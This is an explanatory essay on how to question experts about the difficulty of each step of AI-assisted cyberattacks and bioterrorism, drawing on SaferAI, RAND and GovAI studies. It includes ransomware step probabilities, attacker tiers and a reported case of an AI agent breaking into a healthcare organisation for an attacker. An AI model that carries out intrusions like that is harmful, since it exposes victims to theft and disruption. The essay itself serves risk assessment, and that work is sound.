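# What to ask experts about the steps of an attack: probability, time, cost, failed attempts or skill

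## Attack steps, types of attacker and expert estimates

AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers try to judge whether a new AI model would make a serious cyberattack or biological attack more likely. One common method is to divide the attack into steps and estimate how hard each step is for an attacker with the model and for one without it. Hardly anyone can measure this directly, so the estimates come mostly from experts in fields such as computer security or biology. The experts are asked some version of "how hard is this step?", which they can answer in at least five ways: with a probability, a time, a cost, a number of failed attempts or a level of skill.

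### Five answers for one step

In an invented attack step, a thief must open an office cabinet with a four-digit combination lock and knows nothing about the code. There are 10,000 possible codes, and each takes ten seconds to try.

In ten hours alone with the cabinet, a thief can try 3,600 codes, which gives a 36% probability of success. A thief who can stay until the door opens needs about 14 hours on average and 28 at most, and enters about 5,000 wrong codes on average. The attack costs almost no money and takes no skill beyond turning a dial. The same lock can therefore seem a formidable obstacle or none at all, depending on whether experts are asked about failed attempts or skill.

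If the lock is instead a good key lock, a trained locksmith might open it in ten minutes, usually at the first or second try, while an untrained person would not open it in a month. The locksmith needs little time and has few failed attempts, so success depends mainly on skill, and nobody can state a probability without knowing who the thief is. An expert who calls both locks "moderately hard" might be right about each, but the analyst would learn very little from that answer.

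Each of these quantities needs a more precise definition before a panel can estimate it. A step probability is the chance that a stated attacker completes the step within a stated effort budget (the time, money and people the attacker is allowed), given that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability means little without the budget, because the same thief has a 36% chance of success in ten hours and is certain to succeed in 28. Time to success is how long the attacker works on the step before completing it. It is a distribution rather than a single number, since a lucky thief may find the code on the third try. Cost is the money the attacker spends, and the question has to state whether wages count. The number of failed attempts depends on the chance per attempt, which is the probability that a single try works. For the cabinet, this is 1 in 10,000 on the first code and rises slightly with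 each code the thief rules out. Skill is the hardest of the five to ask about because it has no natural unit. A question can specify a level of training, or it can ask for an ability share, which is the fraction of people or groups of some kind who could complete the step within the effort budget.

For the combination lock, nearly all the numbers can be calculated from how many codes there are and how many seconds each try takes. Nobody knows a real attack step that well, so experts have to estimate whichever quantity they are asked about, and their answers to differently worded questions may be inconsistent.

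### Pathways, bottlenecks and uplift

An attack pathway is the full series of steps that an attacker must complete to cause a given harm. Security specialists usually call it a "kill chain", as does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, in its guidance on cyber risk. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) summarises a well-known seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The stages run from reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target, to the theft or damage that the attacker intended.

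The analyst decides how finely to divide the attack pathway into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, describes a trade-off. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, but when there are many of them, each expert may picture a different way of carrying them out, and the combined figure may then not match any attack that could happen.

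The steps of an attack are rarely equally hard, and much of the interest is in the bottleneck, the step that most limits how many attackers succeed. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, are an unusual case where something close to an experiment took place. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months attackers had used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, take this as evidence that writing such code was the bottleneck for other attackers. The experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed that writing it is much harder than the other tasks, in many cases ten times harder or more.

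Experts can judge how hard a step is by its costs or by its probability of success. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks in the costs of each phase, including time, effort and knowledge, and they asked experts for relative costs. Murray and colleagues put more weight on likelihood, which they suspect carries over better from one kind of risk to another. The two measures can lead to different rankings of the same steps. SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), includes pathways in which reconnaissance and the preparation of tools and accounts arguably cannot fail, so their probability of success is 100%. But the quality of their results varies greatly and changes the odds of the later steps, and AI can help improve it. A panel asked only for probabilities would pass over these steps, even though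 they might rank near the top if the panel estimated weeks of work instead.

AI uplift is the change in any of these quantities when the attacker can use a given AI system, and the choice of quantity matters just as much when measuring it. If the thief has a gadget that tries one code per second, the average time falls from 14 hours to under an hour and a half, and the chance of success within ten hours rises from 36% to 100%. The thief still fails about 5,000 times and still needs no skill, so someone who measured uplift in failed attempts would report none.

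Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. The gadget mostly provides throughput uplift. Studies also measure uplift against different baselines. Murray and colleagues compare with an attacker who makes little or no use of AI, while Halstead and Righetti compare with a world in which AI stops improving, so that attackers still have existing models. Since attackers already use AI, the second comparison will usually show less uplift, and the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

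### Why researchers ask experts, and how a panel answers

For most steps of an attack, there is no good record to count. Murray and colleagues point to the shortage of data on harm that can be traced to AI. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can be but gives little information about any single step. Cyberattacks are common, but counting only the detected ones would underrate the most capable attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, says that most intrusions by states and similarly persistent groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts interviewed for the report said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Failed attempts probably leave even less of a trace.

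So researchers ask people who know the field. Experts tend to be overconfident, to cling to the first number they see and to give way to one another in groups, and researchers have developed several procedures to limit these problems. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It began with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it.

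Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. For a quantity such as hours of work, the answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the limits. For the cabinet, someone might answer 5 hours, 30 hours, 14 hours and 80%. Experts give the limits first so that they think about the extremes before settling on a best guess. One can check the confidence figures over many questions, because an expert who says 70% on ten similar questions should have the truth inside the limits on about seven.

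The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They do not have to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and reveal where experts have read the question differently, which is almost certain to happen with a phrase like "how hard". Each expert then answers again in private, and the organisers combine these second answers mathematically.

Hemming and colleagues leave out the confidence figure when asking for the probability of a single event, because people struggle to say how confident they are in a degree of belief. Murray and colleagues keep all four parts for every parameter, including probabilities. That seems defensible if the expert treats the step probability as a frequency (how many of 100 such groups would get through?), and Hemming and colleagues recommend frequency wording where possible.

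Experts also get tired, and the same guide advises no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Asking about one quantity for each step of a ten-step pathway, for five kinds of attacker, with and without AI, would take 100 questions, or at least five days. Asking about all five quantities would take 500 questions, so in practice a study has to choose which questions to ask.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

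As the key lock example showed, a difficulty estimate has to specify the attacker. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues take their types of attacker from the RAND report, as do Halstead and Righetti. That report sorts operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions in full. Each level covers operations up to roughly the capability described in its row.

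| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None in place beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target |
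| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure; no access to the target, except for insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in a range of professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
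| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The levels describe operations, and a powerful state can also run a cheap one. Halstead and Righetti therefore place each attacker in a tier according to the highest level it can reach. Their small survey suggests about a million attackers in the lowest tier, 10,000 to 100,000 in the next, 100 to 1,000 groups at OC3, 10 to 50 states or similar bodies at OC4 and about five states at OC5. These are rough guesses, but there are probably far fewer attackers in the higher tiers.

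The tiers combine time, money and skill, which a panel might be asked to estimate, with staff and infrastructure. RAND deliberately simplified these into one scale, and describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. Some attackers fit the scale badly. A disgruntled employee is in OC3 with a criminal syndicate, despite having far less money and expertise, because the employee already has access to the organisation and because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That grouping makes sense for a report on defence, but it is less helpful to an expert who has to say what "an OC3 attacker" can do.

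The overlap also makes some questions slightly odd, such as how many months an OC2 attacker would need when the definition allows several weeks. RAND's experts instead scored 38 ways of stealing an AI model from 1 to 5 at each level, where the score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation at that level succeeds. The level fixed the time, money and skill, so only the probability varied.

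This works, but the budgets in the table are for the whole operation, which matters when experts estimate each step separately. If an expert assumes the attacker has the full several weeks and $10,000 at every step, the attacker gets ten times the intended budget in a ten-step attack, and the estimates come out too high. The question has to specify how much of the budget goes to the step.

### What the estimates are for

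A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. A harm threshold is a limit stated in deaths, money or the yearly probability of a disaster. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses limits from Californian and New York law of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

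Step estimates connect the two, and they also have simpler uses. A developer deciding which abilities to test in a model, or a defender with money for one more safeguard, mainly needs the steps in the right order. Almost any of the five quantities will produce an order if the panel uses the same one throughout, although the case of reconnaissance shows that a different quantity may produce a different order. An analyst may also want to know which tiers of attacker can complete a step today and which could do so with AI. An average over all attackers would not show this.

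Estimating total risk requires the most from expert estimates. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm that a success causes, then compare the result with a harm threshold. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, so they can use a panel's step probabilities directly. An analyst would first have to convert estimates of hours, dollars, failed attempts or years of training into a probability or a number of attempts.

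## Asking for the probability that an attacker completes the step

When experts answer with probabilities, the risk calculation can be short. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models ransomware attacks, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. Its baseline for one narrow kind of ransomware attack, without AI, has 10 criminal groups that each make about 200 attempts a year. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is roughly $100 million a year. If AI raised the chance of completing one step from 50% to 75%, the expected damage would rise by half.

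A probability also can't exceed 100%, so if attackers already complete a step half the time, AI can at most double their chance. This limits how far a panel can exaggerate, whereas estimates of cost or failed attempts have no upper limit. Large errors are still possible at the low end of the scale, where an expert who answers 0.1% when the true probability is 10% is wrong by a factor of 100.

Perhaps the bigger advantage is that a probability accounts for the defender. Time, money and skill describe what the attacker puts into a step, but the outcome often depends on the victim. In the last step of the ransomware attack, the victim pays, and SaferAI puts the probability of this at 30%. Panel members who doubted that AI would help with this step pointed to company policy and to the professional negotiators available through the police. It would make little sense to ask how many hours or how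 much training an attacker needs to complete the step, but experts can still estimate how often victims pay.

A panel can also answer the same question for different attackers, targets and AI systems, and the analyst can compare the answers directly.

### SaferAI's two panels

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which SaferAI first tried the question on a single step. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into the systems of a large American company, installs malicious software and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the probability that the group develops and deploys the software. They were to assume that the emails had already worked and that the group could use a language model without restrictions.

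The experts saw a task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and had to assume that it was the hardest one an unnamed LLM could solve. They then estimated the "probability of success of the malicious actor in creating malware using the LLM". They did this for five puzzles, the easiest of which had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. Because the estimates are tied to puzzles rather than to a particular model, they remain usable when a new model comes out. An analyst finds the hardest puzzle that the new model can solve and looks up the estimate for it. This is approximate, since models do not solve puzzles in strict order of difficulty.

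The online workshop lasted two hours, with fifteen minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read and answer alone, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts' responses, a large loss for such a small panel, because discussions afterwards confirmed that the two had misinterpreted the question.

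All the experts started from a baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied in a separate study. The panel estimated that the models of early 2025 raised the probability to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. Much of the spread in the last range came from disagreement between the workshop's two discussion groups.

SaferAI then extended the method to a whole attack in the December 2025 study that contains the ransomware model. The attacker is a group of about ten people at RAND's OC3 level, and the target is a small or medium-sized business with a known flaw in its internet-facing software. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) led the discussion between the two rounds.

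The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics" by what the attacker is trying to achieve. For each tactic, the experts estimated the probability of success given that the previous tactic had succeeded and that the attacker's AI could solve a stated test task. They did not have to consider earlier tactics separately, because in this model an attacker who fails at any tactic cannot go on to the next.

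The full scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 estimates, with a range and written reasons for each. Two rounds took weeks or months. To keep the number down, the researchers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. The baselines came from published data and the researchers' judgement, which one outside expert reviewed.

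| Step in the ransomware attack | Baseline without AI (5th to 95th percentile) | Did the panel estimate the effect of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets; preparing tools | 100% for each | No |
| Getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | Yes |
| Running the attacker's code | 50% (20–90%) | Yes |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | Yes |
| Mapping the network | 85% (70–95%) | No |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | Yes |
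| Gathering data | 90% (75–95%) | No |
| Keeping contact with infected machines | 90% (80–100%) | No |
| Sending the data out | 85% (70–90%) | No |
| Encrypting data and disrupting systems | 80% (60–90%) | Yes |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% (15–50%) | Yes |

The other four quantities were the number of groups, the number of attempts, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

The 85% rule is sensible for any one step, because AI could raise the chance of completing it by a factor of 1.18 at most. But four of the omitted steps in the table have probabilities between 85% and 90%, and an attacker completes all four only about 59% of the time. An AI that made all four certain to succeed would raise the success rate of the whole attack by about 70%, and the panel's answers would not include any of that increase. The missed increase is probably much smaller, because SaferAI saw little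 scope for language models in most of these steps, but that was the researchers' judgement and not the panel's.

### What the question leaves open

Participants in the pilot wanted to know how long the criminal group had to succeed, because the question gave no deadline. One expert wrote that a model able to solve the easiest puzzle would save the attackers a little preparation time but add nothing to their skills, and estimated a 28% chance of success, three percentage points above the baseline. It is hard to say whether that estimate is right without a deadline, because saving time raises the chance of success only if the attackers might otherwise have run out of it.

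The later study names a level of attacker, OC3, but this doesn't solve the problem, because RAND's definition of OC3 allows several months and up to $1 million for one operation. SaferAI's ransomware groups make about 200 attempts a year, and the researchers estimate that an average attempt takes four or five days of one person's work. An expert who pictures ten professionals working on one small company for months will give a much higher probability than one who pictures a few days' work. The probability and the number of attempts have to assume the same effort, because an analyst who multiplies the higher figure by 200 attempts is assuming that the groups have far more staff than they do.

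Repeated use of a tactic causes a different difficulty. Ransomware groups may have to move from machine to machine several times in one attack, and SaferAI asked for one probability that covers every move. Suppose an attack needs five moves, each with a 90% chance of success. If the moves are independent, the attacker completes all five only 59% of the time. If a method that works once keeps working, the probability of completing all five stays close to 90%. An expert who thinks the question is about a single move will answer 90% in both cases.

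SaferAI's researchers knew about this and chose the single question to keep the study manageable. They acknowledge that experts then have to guess how often the tactic occurs and how much one success raises the chance of the next, and that this may make their estimates worse.

It is also unclear how experts should treat partial success. In SaferAI's model, each step either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack. Under this rule, criminals who steal a company's files but fail to encrypt its systems have failed, even though they can still threaten to publish the files. Some ransomware groups now choose to skip encryption and rely on that threat. The analyst can partly solve this by defining success as whatever the next step requires, such as administrator rights on enough machines to stop the company from working. But an intruder who gets in still counts as successful whether or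 not they leave traces that make later detection more likely, so the expert estimating the next step does not know which case to assume.

The question is also ambiguous about which attacker it means, because the many OC3 groups differ in skill. Some members of the ransomware panel argued that AI could raise the average probability of success by helping weaker groups run their code on a victim's machines, even if it didn't help stronger groups. But the weaker groups may also carry out fewer attacks, in which case helping them matters less.

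The expert's answer therefore depends on whether they average over groups or over attacks. Suppose two strong groups carry out 80% of all attacks and succeed 70% of the time, while eight weak groups carry out the rest and succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate is then 38% across groups and 62% across attacks. A calculation that multiplies by the total number of attacks should use the 62%, although "the probability that an OC3 group succeeds" sounds more like the 38%.

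### A share of the tier, or doubt about the whole tier

Because attackers differ, the same percentage can also mean two things. Suppose there are 50,000 professional hackers, and an expert says there is a 0.1% chance that such a hacker could complete a certain step in three months. The expert may mean that one hacker in a thousand has the ability, so 50 of them can do it, and the percentage is an ability share. Or the expert may think professional hackers are much alike and be nearly sure that the step is beyond them. The percentage then expresses uncertainty about a single fact, whether professional hackers can do the step. There is a 0.1% chance that all 50,000 can, and almost certainly none can.

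Both readings give the same averages, so an average does not reveal which is meant. The expected number of capable hackers is 50, and if each capable hacker has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the expected number of attacks is one every two years. But the chance of at least one attack in the year is about 40% on the first reading and 0.1% on the second, where the bad case is about 500 attacks in the same year. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know the chance of a catastrophe this year, though it may not matter to someone adding up average losses from many small attacks.

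Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms, run for the research organisation GovAI with the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how easily the two can be confused. They tested the wording on a few people in two preliminary rounds, because forecasts can be highly sensitive to it. They then surveyed 13 superforecasters and 8 security experts in the summer of 2025, and 13 superforecasters and 4 experts responded to a second wave that winter. Respondents received a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates to avoid influencing the answers.

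For each tier, Halstead and Righetti's model uses the probability that a randomly selected attacker could launch a data-damaging worm within the next year if it wanted to. "Randomly selected" suggests an ability share, since the answer would depend on how many attackers in the tier are capable. But to simplify the analysis, they assume that all attackers in a tier are equally capable. They point out that the question is then the same as asking whether the whole tier can do it.

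How much this matters depends on the size of the tier. The table below uses their rough numbers of attackers and an invented answer of 1% for every tier. The third and fourth columns treat the 1% as the share of attackers able to complete the step, with each attacker's ability independent of the others'.

| Tier | Attackers | Expected number able to do it | Chance that at least one can, if 1% is an ability share | Chance that at least one can, if all are alike |
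|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | About 1 million | 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| OC2 | 10,000–100,000 | 100–1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| OC3 | 100–1,000 | 1–10 | 63% to nearly 100% | 1% |
| OC4 | 10–50 | 0.1–0.5 | 10–40% | 1% |
| OC5 | About 5 | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |

Treating the tier as a single attacker is a tolerable simplification for five leading states, but it can change the result completely for tens of thousands of hackers. Halstead and Righetti multiply the capability figure by the chance that at least one attacker in the tier would be willing to release a worm. With 50,000 hackers, of whom 1% are willing, that chance is practically 100%, so a capability figure of 0.1% gives a 0.1% chance of an attack in the year. But if the respondents meant that 0.1% of the hackers are able, and willingness has nothing to do with ability, the chance of an attack should be about 40%.

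Halstead and Righetti's scenario for future AI itself gives a share of hackers who are able: a study finds that AI enables 25% of OC2 hackers to develop the necessary attack code with three months of full-time effort. They count between 2,500 and 25,000 people in that tier. A respondent who reused the 25% as the tier's capability would imply, if all OC2 hackers are assumed to be alike, a 75% chance that none of them can do it, which contradicts the scenario. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been preferable. That would fix the arithmetic only if experts were also clearly asked to give capability as a share.

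The assumption that attackers are alike is partly right. If widely used software contained no flaw of the right kind, every hacker would fail, whatever their talent. An expert may be unsure whether such a flaw exists and also believe that hackers vary, and a single percentage cannot express both. It would be better to ask how many out of 1,000 such hackers could complete the step in three months, and to request a best guess along with the lowest and highest plausible numbers. The best guess then describes the differences between hackers, and the range shows how unsure the expert is about the tier as a whole.

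*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), an earlier GovAI report, is about individuals or very small groups who might try to start an epidemic. Righetti sorts people by education and directly estimates each group's ability share, the percentage who could make a virus in a laboratory, at present and with an AI that coaches them through both the laboratory work and the planning. The numbers of people in the last column come from multiplying his rounded central estimates.

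| Education | People | Share able at present | Share able with AI | Number able, at present and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 30,000 → 60,000 |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 200,000 → 2.2 million |
| Other | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 200,000 → 2 million |

Righetti's own totals are lower, at about 89,000 at present and 981,000 with AI, because they also account for an estimate of how many people would be caught or stopped. Either way, the biologists have by far the highest share, but nearly all the additional people come from the other two groups. A single probability for "a person attempting this", averaged over everyone in the table, would rise from about 0.2% to 2% without showing whether AI had mainly helped experts or beginners.

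Researchers can also measure an ability share, at least in principle. Righetti defines his AI scenario by a randomised trial in which an additional 10% of science graduates succeed at the laboratory task. If 100 graduates had AI and 100 did not, about ten more would succeed in the group with AI. A trial can't measure a 10% chance that graduates in general are capable, because its results would show either that they are or that they aren't.

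An ability share still doesn't measure how likely an attack is to work. Righetti separately estimates how many people would try and how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic (about 20%). Questions about ability also need a time limit, just as questions about success do. Halstead and Righetti asked about capability over three months in the first wave of the worm survey and over a longer period in the second. More hackers can complete a step in a longer period even if none of them has become more skilled, so a higher answer in the second wave would not by itself mean that respondents thought the attackers were more skilled than before.

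## Asking how much time or money the step takes

When asking for the probability that an attacker completes a step, the question writer has to set a deadline. Asking how long the attacker would have to work to complete the step removes that need, and asking how much money the step would take removes the need to set a budget. Experts can answer in familiar units and, if they have done similar work, compare their answers with past projects. Outsiders can sometimes check the answers too, because firms that test other companies' security charge by the day and brokers advertise what they will pay for attack code.

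Researchers have often worked without real figures. An attack tree is a diagram that branches into the different ways of reaching an attacker's goal. Once every branch has a cost, an analyst can work out the cheapest route. In *Predicting Control Attributes With Bayesian Networks*, Lyon (2013) pointed out that existing work concentrated on the mathematics and did not discuss the values used. He ran a survey to collect estimates of time, cost and skill for a small set of security controls.

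### Gains that a probability misses

Suppose a criminal group has 100 hours available and needs 20 hours to prepare the tools for each attack. It already succeeds almost every time. If AI cuts the work to two hours, the probability of success stays the same, but the group can prepare ten times as many attacks.

Saving time can matter a lot for total harm. If AI cut the work in each of SaferAI's ransomware attempts by a third, only by speeding up steps that already succeed, the same people could make 300 attempts a year instead of 200. Expected damage would rise by half, even though no step's probability of success had changed. SaferAI's experts estimated the number of attempts separately, so their estimates could reflect such a saving, but they had to convert hours saved into extra attempts in their heads.

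In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a change of roughly this kind. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that NCSC officials had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally written for security testing, with cheap AI models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but neither the attacks nor the weaknesses they exploited were new. In a separate case from the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker gave an AI agent basic instructions to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and the agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. AI might not have changed an expert's answer about whether criminals could eventually break into such an organisation, but it would have lowered an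 estimate of the hours they needed.

The finding is weaker evidence against asking for probabilities than it first appears. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also warned that attackers can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The chance of finding it within a week has presumably risen a great deal, and a question with a one-week deadline would capture that increase. Probabilities stop reflecting progress only when attackers already complete the step nearly every time within the effort budget. The finding also describes attacks that had already happened, many of them with cheap models. In December the NCSC followed it with a post about frontier models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

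### Models of the time to break in

Security researchers were interested in the attacker's effort long before language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues argued that security measures should reflect how well a system resists attack, whereas the ratings then in use mostly reflected how extensive its safeguards were. One way to measure resistance is by the time an attacker needs.

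*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) presents a model developed at Idaho National Laboratory for the computers that control industrial equipment. The model estimates time-to-compromise, which is the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one component of a system. It combines three random processes, each with its own distribution of times.

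In the first process, the component has a known flaw and the attacker already has a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The attack then takes one working day on average, whatever the attacker's skill. In the second process, the component has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit, so they pick a flaw and try to find or write an exploit for it. Each try takes 5.8 days. Experts always succeed on the first try. Novices can use only 15% of flaws and may run out of flaws to try. In the third process, the attacker waits for a new flaw or looks for one, which takes an expert 21 days on average and a novice 193.

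The probability that the attacker has an exploit ready is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the number of known flaws in all software, which was 9,447 in the database they used. The model gives a novice 50 exploits and an expert 450. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times of the three processes and u is the chance that the second one fails, the overall average is

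T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

The weakest component in their case study had 19 known flaws. An expert has about a 60% chance of having an exploit ready for one of them, in which case the step takes 1 day. Otherwise the expert needs the second process, which takes 5.8 days and never fails for an expert, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. They calculate 55.5 days for a novice. Engineers then removed 86% of the system's flaws, but the weakest component still had 11, and the expert's time rose only to 3.8 days.

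The 2.9 days is an average over two quite different situations, and an expert who gives a single figure for a step has to work out such an average unaided. It would probably be better to ask how likely the attacker is to have an exploit ready, how long the step takes with one, and how long it takes without one. The answers would also show where AI helps. If AI let attackers write a missing exploit in a day, the expert's average would fall from 2.9 days to one, entirely because of the 40% of cases in which the attacker started without an exploit.

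McQueen and colleagues warn that they have not validated the estimates, and they chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily". *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, a 2018 revision, identifies mathematical shortcomings in the original and replaces its four skill levels with a continuous scale.

Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, divide a system into zones and model the attacker's route through them, borrowing from biologists' models of predators. The result is an interval of average times for an attacker of a stated skill level. They meant it for comparing designs, so that a manager could see which safeguard adds the most delay for its price. Comparing designs is less ambitious than predicting how long a real attack will take, and errors that affect both designs equally matter less in a comparison.

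Real intrusion times are also more spread out than simple models assume. McQueen and colleagues assume that usable new flaws turn up at a constant rate. Many models make the same assumption about intrusions, and Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* tested it on nearly three years of detected intrusions across more than 260,000 computers. Distributions with longer tails fitted the data significantly better. In such distributions, a few very long times pull the average well above the typical time, so a panel should be asked for a range or the median. Holm also measured time from the defender's side, where months without an intrusion may only mean that nobody was trying.

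### Calendar time, working time and person-months

McQueen and colleagues based their one-day average partly on an experiment in which pairs of amateur attackers took about four hours to break in. The researchers could not tell whether the four hours was each pair's combined time or the time each person spent. They settled on the second reading, which gives a combined time of eight hours.

A panel can make the same mistake with much larger numbers if its members confuse calendar time, working time and person-months. Calendar time runs from the start of the work to its completion, including nights and weeks of waiting. Working time counts only the hours when someone is working on the step. Person-months add up the work of everyone involved, so three people working full time for four months use 12 person-months. The model from Idaho mixes these measures. It uses time as a measure of the attacker's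 effort, but its 5.8 days is the average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of an exploit anywhere in the world, and its third process can consist entirely of waiting.

AI widens the differences between calendar time, machine time and staff time. An agent can work through the night, and an attacker can run many copies at once, so a step might take an afternoon of calendar time, hundreds of hours of machine work and a few minutes of a person's attention. Which one to ask about depends on how the estimate will be used. Defenders who need to install a fix before an attack arrives care about calendar time, while the number of attacks a criminal group can run depends more on its staff's time.

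The WannaCry worm shows how much calendar time and total effort can differ, even without AI. It spread using EternalBlue, one of the leaked National Security Agency (NSA) exploits. WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, four weeks after EternalBlue became public on 14 April. But security researchers had found an early version in February that had no means of spreading, and Halstead and Righetti put the work at three months or more. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and most systems would have it within several months, so a lone hacker who needed a year to do the same total work would have finished too late.

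### Rating AI by the time people need

Researchers also use human working time to describe how capable an AI model is. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's "time horizon" is the human time at which its success rate is 50%. A model with a horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. SaferAI's pilot study similarly ranked hacking puzzles by how long the fastest human team had taken.

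Asking for time appeals to panel designers because expert estimates and AI test results would then share a unit. If experts think a professional needs two weeks for a step, an analyst can compare that with the time horizon of a new model. The comparison is rough, because an hour of one kind of work can be far easier to automate than an hour of another. Trying 5,000 codes on the office cabinet takes a person 14 hours, but a program could try them on a digital version of the lock in a fraction of a second. The human times used in the AI tests also come only from people who finished, so a puzzle that one brilliant team solved in an hour and every other team abandoned counts as a one-hour puzzle.

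Test makers also run out of tasks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range, or practice network for hacking, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The range simulates a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (AFP, 2026). When several models pass the hardest test, pass-or-fail results no longer separate them, but the time and money each model used still could. To extend a scale of human hours, someone has to pay skilled people to work on tasks that last weeks.

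### Tracking the cost of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues include time, expertise, tools and infrastructure among the costs that AI could reduce. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, and AI that does part of the work reduces that cost even if the attacker spends no money.

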